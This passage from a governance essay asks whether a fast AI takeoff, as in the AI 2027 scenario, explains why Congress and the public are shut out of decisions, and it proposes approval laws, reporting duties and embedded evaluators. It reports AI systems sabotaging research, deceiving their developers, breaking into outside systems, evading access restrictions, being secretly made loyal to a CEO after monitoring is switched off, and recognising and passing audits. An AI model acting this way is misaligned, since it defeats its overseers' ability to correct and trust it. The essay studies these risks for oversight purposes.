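The two governments announced a continuing dialogue later that month, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House promised the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both describe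 the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither gives it the power to make rules.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of the main result on AI, an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that use it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it wouldn't affect a company using AI to build better AI.

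The next round of the dialogue was due on November 27, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said Chinese negotiators hoped to define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what would happen if it didn't. An American hotline with penalties for failing to report incidents would be a significant commitment. Bessent described a more modest agenda in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), where he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models "before their release".

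Like OpenBrain's promise to Britain, that wording would not cover Agent-4, because it is about testing before release and Agent-4 is never released to the public. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the US and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would leave the same gap.

The incident channel could be useful sooner. The 1963 hotline took ten weeks to install, and an AI version needs no new technology. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The United States has no federal reporting law yet, though the FRONTIER Act would create one. The Chinese account also quotes a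 California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could begin cooperating while Washington moves slowly.

Triolo's example of something worth reporting is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. OpenAI's agents have already got into an Australian government data portal, and a quick call could stop a government from mistaking an accident like that for an attack. It's much less likely that anyone would use the channel to report Agent-4. In September 2027 Agent-4 hasn't broken into anything in China, and OpenBrain has only circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging research. Reporting this would reveal to China how advanced the American project was and that it was in trouble.

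Few people expect the talks to go much further soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The AI dialogue also grew out of trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Still, Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December, so they would already be in contact if they wanted a deal in an emergency.

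### The United Nations

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council about AI on September 23, 2026. A briefing doesn't commit the Council's fifteen members to anything.

The UN Security Council is the only international body that could order a pause in time. It can quickly make decisions that bind every UN member. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered all countries to make financing terrorism a crime. But a binding resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The White House in AI 2027 would veto an order to stop OpenBrain, and the real one would probably do the same. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA.

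Britain or France could still call for an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council on the day of the leak, and America couldn't veto the decision to hold it. American diplomats would then have to answer questions about Agent-4 in public, or refuse to. If a veto blocked the Council from acting, the General Assembly could meet within 24 hours and recommend a pause, but it couldn't require one.

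The Assembly also created a scientific panel of forty experts in August 2025 to give governments independent advice on AI. Its mandate excludes military AI, and it has no right to inspect a company's models. It reports once a year, so it could publish one report just before a nine-month takeoff began and the next after superintelligence had arrived.

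## Is the short window the reason, or would the same people decide anyway?

For the most part, the same people would decide anyway. In AI 2027, OpenBrain and the White House control the project and hide its progress before the takeoff begins, and they still control it after superintelligence arrives. A short takeoff does hurt outsiders, mainly because it leaves them little time to reverse a decision once they learn about it.

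The short window would explain why Congress is left out if Congress needed years to act. The forecast has superintelligence arriving about a year after the first superhuman coder, so Congress would act too late, and the decisions would fall to company leaders and the President, who can decide within days. But Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in thirteen days, and even a three-month takeoff, the fast end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval, would last more than six times as long. Something besides the short window must therefore be keeping Congress out.

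### Five possible causes

At least four other causes could have the same effect as slow decisions, and all five are present in the story.

| Possible cause | How it keeps outsiders out | When it first appears in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow decisions | They need longer to decide than the takeoff lasts | March 2027, when the takeoff begins |
| Secrecy | They don't know there is a decision to make | January 2027, when only about 250 authorised people know what Agent-2 can do |
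| Existing authority | The company owns the AI, and the President can use contracts and laws he already has | Late 2026, when the Defense Department starts contracting with OpenBrain |
| Fear of losing a race | Leaders refuse any delay, including a delay to consult others | Late 2025, when OpenBrain is already racing China and its American rivals |
| Better AI advice | Insiders can plan and persuade with help that outsiders lack | June 2027, when OpenBrain's leaders increasingly ask Agent-3 about strategy |

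Secrecy, existing authority and the race all come before the takeoff, so its length can't have caused them. OpenBrain's leaders expect AI to speed up their research, which may make them more secretive, but they would have commercial and military reasons for secrecy even if they expected slow progress.

The AI Futures Project gives reasons besides speed for who would decide. In the footnote where it calls Congress and the courts too slow, it also mentions their deference to the President and lists what the White House can do for OpenBrain: cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow its competitors. OpenBrain's leaders would want that help however long the takeoff lasted.

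### Why speed might favour a President

The classic argument for a fast executive comes from Alexander Hamilton's defense of the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788. Hamilton wanted one President rather than an executive council because he thought "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one person than to a group. He wanted the legislature to be slower, because disagreement there encourages careful thought and restrains the majority.

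Hamilton was dividing work between two branches that would both keep working, not explaining why one of them might stop taking part. He also attributed both speed and secrecy to having a single person in charge, which makes it hard to tell whether speed or secrecy keeps a legislature out of a secret project.

AI 2027's Oversight Committee is close to what Hamilton feared. He warned that members of a council can blame one another for a bad decision, so the public never learns whom to punish. He also thought a council of six to a dozen was small enough for an "artful leader" to unite, which would make it more dangerous than one ruler. Ten people vote on Agent-4 in October 2027, and the public in the story has no obvious way to find out how each one voted. If the President had ordered OpenBrain to keep using Agent-4, voters would at least know whom to blame.

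In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman links the decline of legislatures to speed. He argues that the executive was meant to react quickly while legislatures and courts deliberated, so a faster society upsets the balance between them. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* quotes his view that liberal democracy depended on the "slow rather than fast passage of time".

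But the decline Scheuerman describes took much longer than a takeoff. *Globalization and Exceptional Powers* traces it through the whole twentieth century, as legislatures across the rich democracies lost power and executives gained vague grants of lawmaking authority. If he is right, speed helped create the powers that AI 2027's President uses, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, decades before OpenBrain existed, and a slower takeoff wouldn't take them away.

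Other theorists doubt that democracy is badly suited to fast events, since faster communication can also speed up debate. They argue that rapid change makes people anxious, less willing to compromise, and therefore more likely to turn to a single leader. If so, legislators might have enough time to decide and still prefer to let the President decide.

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule compare the responses to two real emergencies, the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. They found that politics shaped the result more than legal limits did both times. Congress acted in time in both cases, but it did so by giving the executive large new powers. It authorised military force three days after the September 11 attacks.

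Executives usually gain authority in an emergency, so Vermeule (2008) asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them after weighing the evidence. In AI 2027, Congress has no chance to make that judgment and grants no new power. The White House obtains its seats on the Oversight Committee by amending a contract, and the President relies on powers that earlier Congresses gave him for other purposes. This makes AI 2027 a worse case for Congress than either of the two that Posner and Vermeule studied.

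### A five-year takeoff that stays secret

Suppose the takeoff lasted from March 2027 to March 2032, as it might if AI stopped getting better at research, but OpenBrain and the White House kept it secret. Congress would have time to pass a law like the CHIPS Act, which took 26 months, and set up an agency to enforce it, but wouldn't know the law was needed. Americans would vote for a President in 2028 and for a new House in 2030 without knowing about the most important project in the country. A new President might replace some of the officials involved, but the decisions would stay with the White House and OpenBrain.

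The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, came close to this. It lasted about three years and cost about $2 billion, but most legislators who voted for the money didn't know what it was for. Officials told a few congressional leaders in 1944. Harry Truman, who led a Senate investigation of war spending, agreed not to look into the project's factories and didn't get a full briefing until he was President.

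A longer takeoff would make the secret harder to keep. If there was a 10% chance of a major leak each month, the secret would have a 39% chance of lasting nine months, but only a 0.2% chance of lasting five years. If the monthly chance was 2%, those figures would be 83% and 30%. A real project might get better at preventing leaks over time, but it would also have more former employees who could talk. The extra time would therefore help outsiders partly by giving them more chances to find out.

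After September 11, the National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records for more than eleven years. A few legislators and judges knew, but the public couldn't debate the programme and the people affected couldn't challenge it. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order about it in June 2013. A federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection a month later. For over a decade, secrecy had kept outsiders from stopping the programme, but they stopped it within two years of the leak.

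Those two years are also the best evidence that speed matters. In AI 2027's race ending, outsiders have only two months between the leak and superintelligence. American courts have often deferred to Presidents during a crisis and reasserted themselves afterwards, and legislators can investigate a mistake and avoid repeating it. None of that helps if the people in charge can use superintelligence to make their power permanent, which the AI Futures Project thinks the Oversight Committee could probably do. A five-year takeoff would leave time to correct some mistakes before that became possible.

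The AI 2027 team's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence, spread power more widely and keep the process reversible, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. If a shortage of time were the whole problem, delaying superintelligence until 2040 would be enough.

### A one-year takeoff with Congress informed

If the takeoff lasted a year but Congress learned in March 2027 what Agent-3 can do, who makes the decisions would depend a lot on whether the public learned too.

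A secret briefing might achieve very little. In 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't evaluate it because the security rules stopped him from consulting his staff. He put a copy of the letter in a safe, and the programme continued. The public found out from the New York Times more than two years later.

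In the story, Congress reacts in October, but it would probably react in the spring if the information were public. Legislators would send subpoenas in March or April and could hold hearings by May. They could vote on a short bill in the summer, before OpenBrain had built Agent-4. That would be much better than learning about Agent-4 two months before superintelligence.

But the President would still support OpenBrain, as he does in July when its rivals ask for regulation, and he could veto any bill. Congress had much longer than a year to debate American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, which began in 2015. Both houses voted to end that support in 2019, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the Senate failed to override him.

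Public knowledge could change a decision without changing who makes it. In the slowdown ending, fear of a backlash helps persuade the committee to give both parties equal access to its AI. Seven months of hearings and protests might also change two votes on Agent-4, enough to reverse the decision. In the race ending, however, the October outcry doesn't stop the committee from racing.

### Changing the rules, the race or the advisers

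Who decides during the takeoff depends most on who already has authority. Suppose Congress had passed a law before the takeoff that barred OpenBrain from using a model like Agent-4 until an independent agency approved it. The agency would then have a say in September 2027 even if it worked slowly, because OpenBrain would have to wait for its decision.

Drug companies already work under a rule like this. They can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the FDA keeps its influence however long it takes. It can also act quickly. In 2020 it authorised Pfizer's COVID vaccine three weeks after the company applied. A slow institution loses its say only if others can act without waiting for it, and OpenBrain doesn't need anyone's permission to train Agent-4 or use it internally.

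An approval law could still fail if Congress suspended it in an emergency, or if a President who could fire the agency's head got the decision he wanted. Both are limits on the agency's authority that a longer takeoff wouldn't remove.

Removing the race would probably change what OpenBrain's leaders decide, but they would still be the ones deciding. If DeepCent were two years behind instead of two months, they might well agree to stop using Agent-4.

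A short takeoff does make the race more frightening. Two months is more than a fifth of a nine-month takeoff, but only a thirtieth of a five-year one, so OpenBrain would give up much more progress by losing a two-month lead in the faster takeoff. Fear of China also gives the White House a reason for the security clearances and secrecy that keep other people out, so a short takeoff does some of its harm indirectly, by making these measures easier to defend.

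Better AI advice matters mostly later in the scenario, because OpenBrain and the White House exclude Congress before they have an AI worth consulting on strategy. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 are working at 75 times human speed and preparing reports on the hundred questions leaders are most likely to ask. With the same help, legislators could draft and check a bill in hours, but they would still have to agree on what it should do.

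When the committee gives both parties the same access to Safer-3, the election becomes fairer, but the committee keeps its power because it still controls the AI. In an appendix on power grabs, the AI Futures Project warns that whoever controls the AI could give rivals advice that looks helpful but is secretly harmful. It also describes a chief executive who is authorized to give the AI orders and tells it to make its successors secretly loyal to him. The project thinks this would probably be legal. Ordinary authority over a company could then become an advantage that lasts despite any law Congress passed later.

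### "Much too slow"

AI 2027 addresses the speed argument late in its slowdown ending, in September 2028. Superintelligence has existed for five months, and the Vice President is running for President. Voters at town halls ask him who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats who understand Safer-4, but gives no details. His opponent wants more information and argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be "much too slow" when events are still moving fast. Most of the public accepts this.

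By then, the takeoff is over, and most of the other reasons for excluding Congress have weakened. The United States and China agreed on a treaty in July and have started replacing their chips to enforce it. Both presidential candidates have roughly equal use of the AI. Yet the committee is still in charge, and the public still knows little about how it works.

The Vice President has a point about the pace of events. Robot factories are multiplying, the chip replacement will take several more months, and an emergency could require an answer within hours. Changing who controls the AI now would carry some risk, which might justify a delay, but he doesn't promise to hand over control when things calm down.

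His argument also applies to his own side. In April, almost a million copies of Safer-4 were working at 40 times human speed. At that pace, each copy would do about 80 days of work during a two-day committee meeting, and about 17 months of work while Congress spent thirteen days on a bill. Neither the committee nor Congress could approve every step. They could only set general rules and goals, and the committee was slow at that too. In March its members were already avoiding the question of whose interests the AI should serve.

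Congress could control Safer-4 without voting on every order. It sets the military's budget and passes laws about what soldiers may do, but it doesn't command them in battle. It could similarly decide whom the AI obeys and leave daily decisions to officials. Some decisions should be slow. *Time and the Separation of Powers* (Scheuerman, 2024) discusses the idea that personal freedom depends on dividing the state's authority. A legislature that takes a month to approve a change in whom the AI obeys may be doing its job.

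Speed is therefore mainly a justification in this exchange. It still has an effect, because voters who believe Congress is too slow put less pressure on the committee to give up its power.

A similar excuse appears earlier in the slowdown ending. In November 2027, a few insiders fantasise about taking over the world. The AI Futures Project imagines one telling himself that he must act before the President claims the AIs, and that "we'll figure out the rest later", while the President thinks much the same about the company's chief executive. Each uses the possibility that the other will act first as a reason to skip any proper process.

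AI 2027's account of what could happen next doesn't depend on how fast Congress works. If some committee members planned to subvert democracy, others might tell Congress or the press. A divided committee couldn't turn all the AIs against Congress, so legislators could have real influence. The scenario is fiction, so it can show only what its writers find plausible. They think a committee would plausibly keep power after the original emergency had passed, and that information and internal disagreement might weaken its control.

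### Rules made before the emergency

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of English, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can act quickly and still think carefully if they do the thinking beforehand. Someone who has learned CPR can act within seconds because other people have already worked out the steps and the rescuer has practised them. Scarry takes the same view of the constitutional rule that Congress must declare war, and since that rule exists for emergencies, an emergency is a poor reason to ignore it.

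Scarry had also written about United Airlines Flight 93, which hijackers seized on September 11, 2001. Within about half an hour, passengers had phoned people on the ground, learned about the other attacks, voted to fight back and begun their assault. The passengers were ordinary people, and they still had time to share information and vote.

Posner and Vermeule explain crisis lawmaking through the work of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt thought that legislators can't write rules for real emergencies in advance because such emergencies have no precedent. Scarry's example of CPR suggests a reply, since people know that somebody will need it even though they don't know who. Similarly, Congress can predict that a company may one day suspect its best model of deceiving it, a situation AI 2027 described in 2025, even though it can't predict exactly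 how a model like Agent-4 will behave.

Legislators could settle in advance whom a company must tell about evidence against its model and who then decides whether to stop it. It is harder to settle how much evidence should be enough. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, so a rule that required proof would let OpenBrain keep using it, but a rule that stopped a project after any suspicious result might shut down every AI company.

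AI 2027 also shows how a rule made in advance can fail. OpenBrain and the government agree on an emergency shutdown system in August 2027, but a month later the company keeps running Agent-4 despite its safety team's warning. The agreement gives no outsider the right to use the system. For Scarry's approach to work, someone would need the authority to stop Agent-4 and a reason to do it.

### What happened in 2026

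The real events of 2026 partly test the speed argument. AI was advancing fast, but nobody had announced a superhuman coder, so no takeoff was forcing anyone to decide within months. AI companies still made the most important decisions about their models themselves.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused most other training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had dropped its planned October release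 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

These companies were more cautious than OpenBrain. They slowed down despite having close competitors, so fear of losing a race doesn't always prevent a slowdown. But a two-week pause delays much less research at 2026's pace than it would when AI does a year of research every week. The companies also decided for themselves when to start again.

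Outsiders often learned about problems late. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn about it until September. Each delay was about three months, or a third of AI 2027's nine-month takeoff. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the attack on its own systems and announced it within days.

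These delays happened without any takeoff. A company that reported late may have been slow to discover the problem rather than hiding it. Either way, a government that hears about a break-in three months later can't help decide whether to keep the agents running in the meantime.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On October 4, he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Congress didn't vote on the accord or the force.

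Speed doesn't explain why the President led the response. The accord came eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while Congress took only seven weeks to pass the TikTok law in 2024. The President's advantage was that he needed only six companies to agree, and they could accept terms they were comfortable with.

Legislators and regulators also reacted within weeks of having something to investigate. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an investigation of several AI companies. New York's city council questioned people from the industry on October 5. Such inquiries can uncover what a company did, but the company can normally keep using its models while investigators work.

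By December 2026, nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law, and outsiders such as METR could study unreleased models only with a company's permission.

This is decent evidence that companies and the White House can keep control without a takeoff to hurry them, but weaker evidence about why. The companies already had secrecy and legal control of their models, the President opposed strict regulation, and Republicans ran both houses of Congress. Any of these could have mattered most.

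Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so deference to a President of the same party will no longer be a possible explanation. If the new Congress gets early information about the companies' best models and still can't affect how the companies use them, the most likely reason will be that it lacks the authority. If it gets a reporting law enacted or forces a company to change course, deference to the President probably explains much of what happened in 2026.

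## Should others have a say, and how could they get one in time?

Other people should have a say in at least two decisions: whom the AIs obey, and whether to keep using an AI that may be deceiving its makers. A mistake on either could be permanent, and everyone would have to live with it. A small group is better placed to run the project day to day, and a law that Congress writes in a panic could easily be a bad one. Most proposals for including others therefore depend on somebody acting before the superhuman coder arrives, while there is still time to debate the details.

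### The case against a few people deciding

Seizing a country has usually required the cooperation of thousands of people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups argues that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. O'Keefe similarly argues that soldiers and civil servants fear prosecution and have consciences, but a government could build AIs that simply obey.

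The AI Futures Project warns that a chief executive might make the AIs secretly loyal to him. A President could also take control openly, by claiming that the military's AIs must follow his orders as commander-in-chief. If developers had rushed the training and put obedience ahead of the law, the AIs might follow any order that wasn't flagrantly illegal. A President with a good enough pretext could then use them for a coup.

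The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from October 2025, describes a scenario in which OpenBrain's AIs become secretly loyal to its chief executive. In July 2027, he fears that the government will push him aside. He has a private copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. In August, he uses a hunt for spies as a pretext to get extra access and switch off the monitoring, and copies of Agent-3 retrain OpenBrain's AIs to serve him. When the President sets up an Oversight Committee later that year, its members think they share control of Agent-4, but Agent-4 already works for the chief executive. Rival companies later insist on auditing Agent-4's successor, which recognises their tests and passes them.

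The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, if AIs themselves don't take over. Someone who thought an AI takeover had a 50% chance would halve those figures to get an overall chance of 1% to 10%. Counting small groups as well as individuals would raise the estimates.

These are one team's guesses, and the story assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company is far ahead, and that its chief executive wants to rule. The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can check an AI's goals, the chief executive can't be sure that it is loyal to him and not just using him. But the project also thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent such a takeover much more easily than it could prevent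 misalignment, so even a 2% chance of one would justify precautions.

The argument from democratic legitimacy applies even if everyone on the Oversight Committee is honest and careful. They would still be choosing how much risk of extinction or tyranny eight billion people should face, and almost none of those people could question the committee's reasons or remove its members. The AI Futures Project also argues for sharing power with Congress on practical grounds, because a larger group is more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders.

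### The case for it

The President has a better claim to decide than anyone else on the committee. He won a national election, while a member of Congress answers to only one state or district. Voters know whom to blame for his decisions, and he can already order a nuclear strike on his own authority.

A President who won on other issues has no mandate to choose what a superintelligence should value, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. OpenBrain's executives, who make most of the early decisions, weren't elected at all. Congress arguably has no clearer mandate than the President, so the better reason to include it is that anyone trying to misuse the AI would have to win over many more people, who have different interests and answer to different voters.

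Consulting more people makes leaks more likely. In AI 2027, though, China steals Agent-2 when only about 250 people know its full capabilities, so limiting who knows doesn't guarantee secrecy. To decide whether OpenBrain should continue, legislators need to know how fast the research is going and what the safety team has found, but not the algorithms.

Delay is a more serious drawback. If DeepCent is two months behind, a month of hearings uses up half of America's lead. Supporters of wider consultation can answer that a lead makes people safer only if someone is willing to use part of it to check a suspect model. That is persuasive if Agent-4 is dangerous, but nobody on the committee knows for certain that it is.

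In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the treelike giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. The comparison illustrates why a company might not want to wait for Congress. But the hobbits need Treebeard's help, so they are trying to rouse him.

Congress can also do lasting harm when it acts in a hurry. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* warns that a backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. After September 11, Congress hastily passed an authorisation of force that rested on a single sentence, and thirteen years later President Obama relied on it to bomb the Islamic State. The main flaw of that law was how much it let Presidents do, so it is a better argument for writing rules before an emergency than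 for leaving everything to the President.

### Deciding beforehand

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when an AI can do a specified thing, so legislators who use one don't have to guess when the takeoff will begin. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if they find any, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The versions it considers range from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty to pause.

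Congress and the President would have to enact that duty before the superhuman coder arrives, and someone would have to know how to test for the trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework for basing its most important requirements on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. A trigger based on research speed would have the same problem. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was uncertain enough that a company in that position could plausibly deny having crossed a threshold of 2. Congress could set the threshold low and require the company to prove it hasn't been crossed, though this would cause some false alarms.

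O'Keefe proposes a rule that depends on how the government uses AI, so nobody would have to measure research speed. Congress would choose the uses most open to abuse and ban AI from them by default. These might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and deploying troops inside the country. To use a particular system for one of these purposes, the President would have to send Congress its technical details, safeguards and test results. Congress could demand changes, then pass an ordinary law approving the system. Officials who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who helped them.

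Because the default is a ban, a deadlocked Congress would hold the President back. O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a dysfunctional Congress would cripple the government, but thinks automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous. He would give Congress its own AI research office, with staff for each party and clearance to examine classified systems.

By August 2027, five months after the superhuman coder arrives in AI 2027, the President is asking about connecting AIs to military command systems. Congress would need to have the ban in place by then and to start hiring for the new office much earlier. But the ban would apply only to the government's AIs, so it wouldn't stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4 to build Agent-5.

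O'Keefe also suggests expiry dates for the riskiest approvals. Congress could then end a permission by doing nothing, as it can with the Defense Production Act. The law behind the bulk collection of phone records lapsed this way, and Congress voted to end the collection the next day. But if a restriction had an expiry date, Congress would have to act to keep it.

### One rule over twelve months

Suppose Congress passes a law with these terms before the takeoff:

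- When AI makes a company's research 5 times faster, or can do all its coding, the company must tell a federal agency and the leaders of both parties in Congress within a week. It must also announce publicly that it has crossed the threshold.
- The company can keep using AI to do its research for 90 days. After that it needs a permit from Congress, which lasts another 90 days.
- If the company's safety team or outside evaluators report signs that a model is sabotaging research, the company must stop using that model for 30 days while others examine the evidence.

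Each permit would have to be an ordinary law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't change people's legal rights by a vote of just one house.

The table scales the hand calculation's ten months evenly to twelve. It assumes Congress grants every permit on time and nobody reports sabotage, so the rule never slows the takeoff. Month 0 is when the superhuman coder arrives.

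| Month | Research speed-up | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | The company has a week to report the superhuman coder |
| 1 | 6 | Evaluators check its figures, and congressional committees get closed briefings |
| 2 | 7 | Committees hold public hearings, and the President proposes a permit |
| 3 | 9 | Congress grants the first permit |
| 4 | 12 | Evaluators report to Congress on how the company is using it |
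| 5 | 18 | Evaluators warn that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is weeks away |
| 6 | 27 | The SAR has arrived, and Congress grants a second permit |
| 7 | 36 | Evaluators report on what the SAR is building |
| 8 | 52 | The company applies for a third permit |
| 9 | 95 | Congress grants the third permit |
| 10 | 280 | The superintelligent AI researcher has arrived, but no vote is due |
| 11 | 490 | The company does more than a year of research every day |
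| 12 | 2,000 | Superintelligence arrives as the third permit expires |

Congress would vote three times before superintelligence, compared with none in AI 2027. But the company would do about four years of human-speed research under the first permit, 12 years under the second and 120 under the third. If Congress instead limited each permit to one year of human-speed research, it would have to vote every four days by month nine. The vote in month six would therefore be the most important, when Congress could still decide whether an AI researcher should build its own successors.

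In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team also raises its concerns about Agent-4 in month six. Under this rule, OpenBrain would have to stop using Agent-4 even though the evidence was circumstantial. The 30-day limit would keep a weak accusation from ending the project, but 30 days might be too short for evaluators to find out whether the accusation was true. Congress could refuse the second permit if the evaluators hadn't found out.

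Congress could still choose unwisely under the rule, and fear of China might lead it to approve every permit. A President could also refuse to enforce the law, as Trump did with the TikTok ban. The hardest objection to answer is that the rule would stop only American companies. A 30-day pause would use up half of OpenBrain's two-month lead, and refusing a permit would eventually erase the lead entirely unless China stopped too.

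### Telling outsiders sooner

Legislators can't use a trigger if they don't know a company has reached it. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require AI companies to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they have automated their research. Congress would need to require these reports well before the coder arrives, so that officials could compare new reports with earlier ones. But in AI 2027 the White House already knows what OpenBrain is doing, so another confidential report to the executive branch wouldn't help anyone else. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favours telling the public, and points out that companies don't have to disclose most of this information.

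Quarterly reports would also be too slow later in a takeoff. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an additional report whenever a model gains a listed capability or "effective compute" grows by a set amount. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency doubles in about seven and a half months. If research went 25 times faster, it would double in nine days, so reports would become more frequent as research sped up.

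Whistleblowers can fill gaps in official reports. California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting employees of a government project who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Neither protection would clearly cover someone who gave a classified memo to a newspaper, which is how the public learns about Agent-4 in AI 2027. Congress could offer a safer route by requiring a few of its members to receive such reports, but those members would face the same limits on speaking publicly as Senator Rockefeller did.

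Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. Amodei pledged on September 12, 2026 to bring them into Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk team. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

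OpenAI has done less. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get the access each evaluation needs instead of an employee's general access. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

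Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them attribute their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

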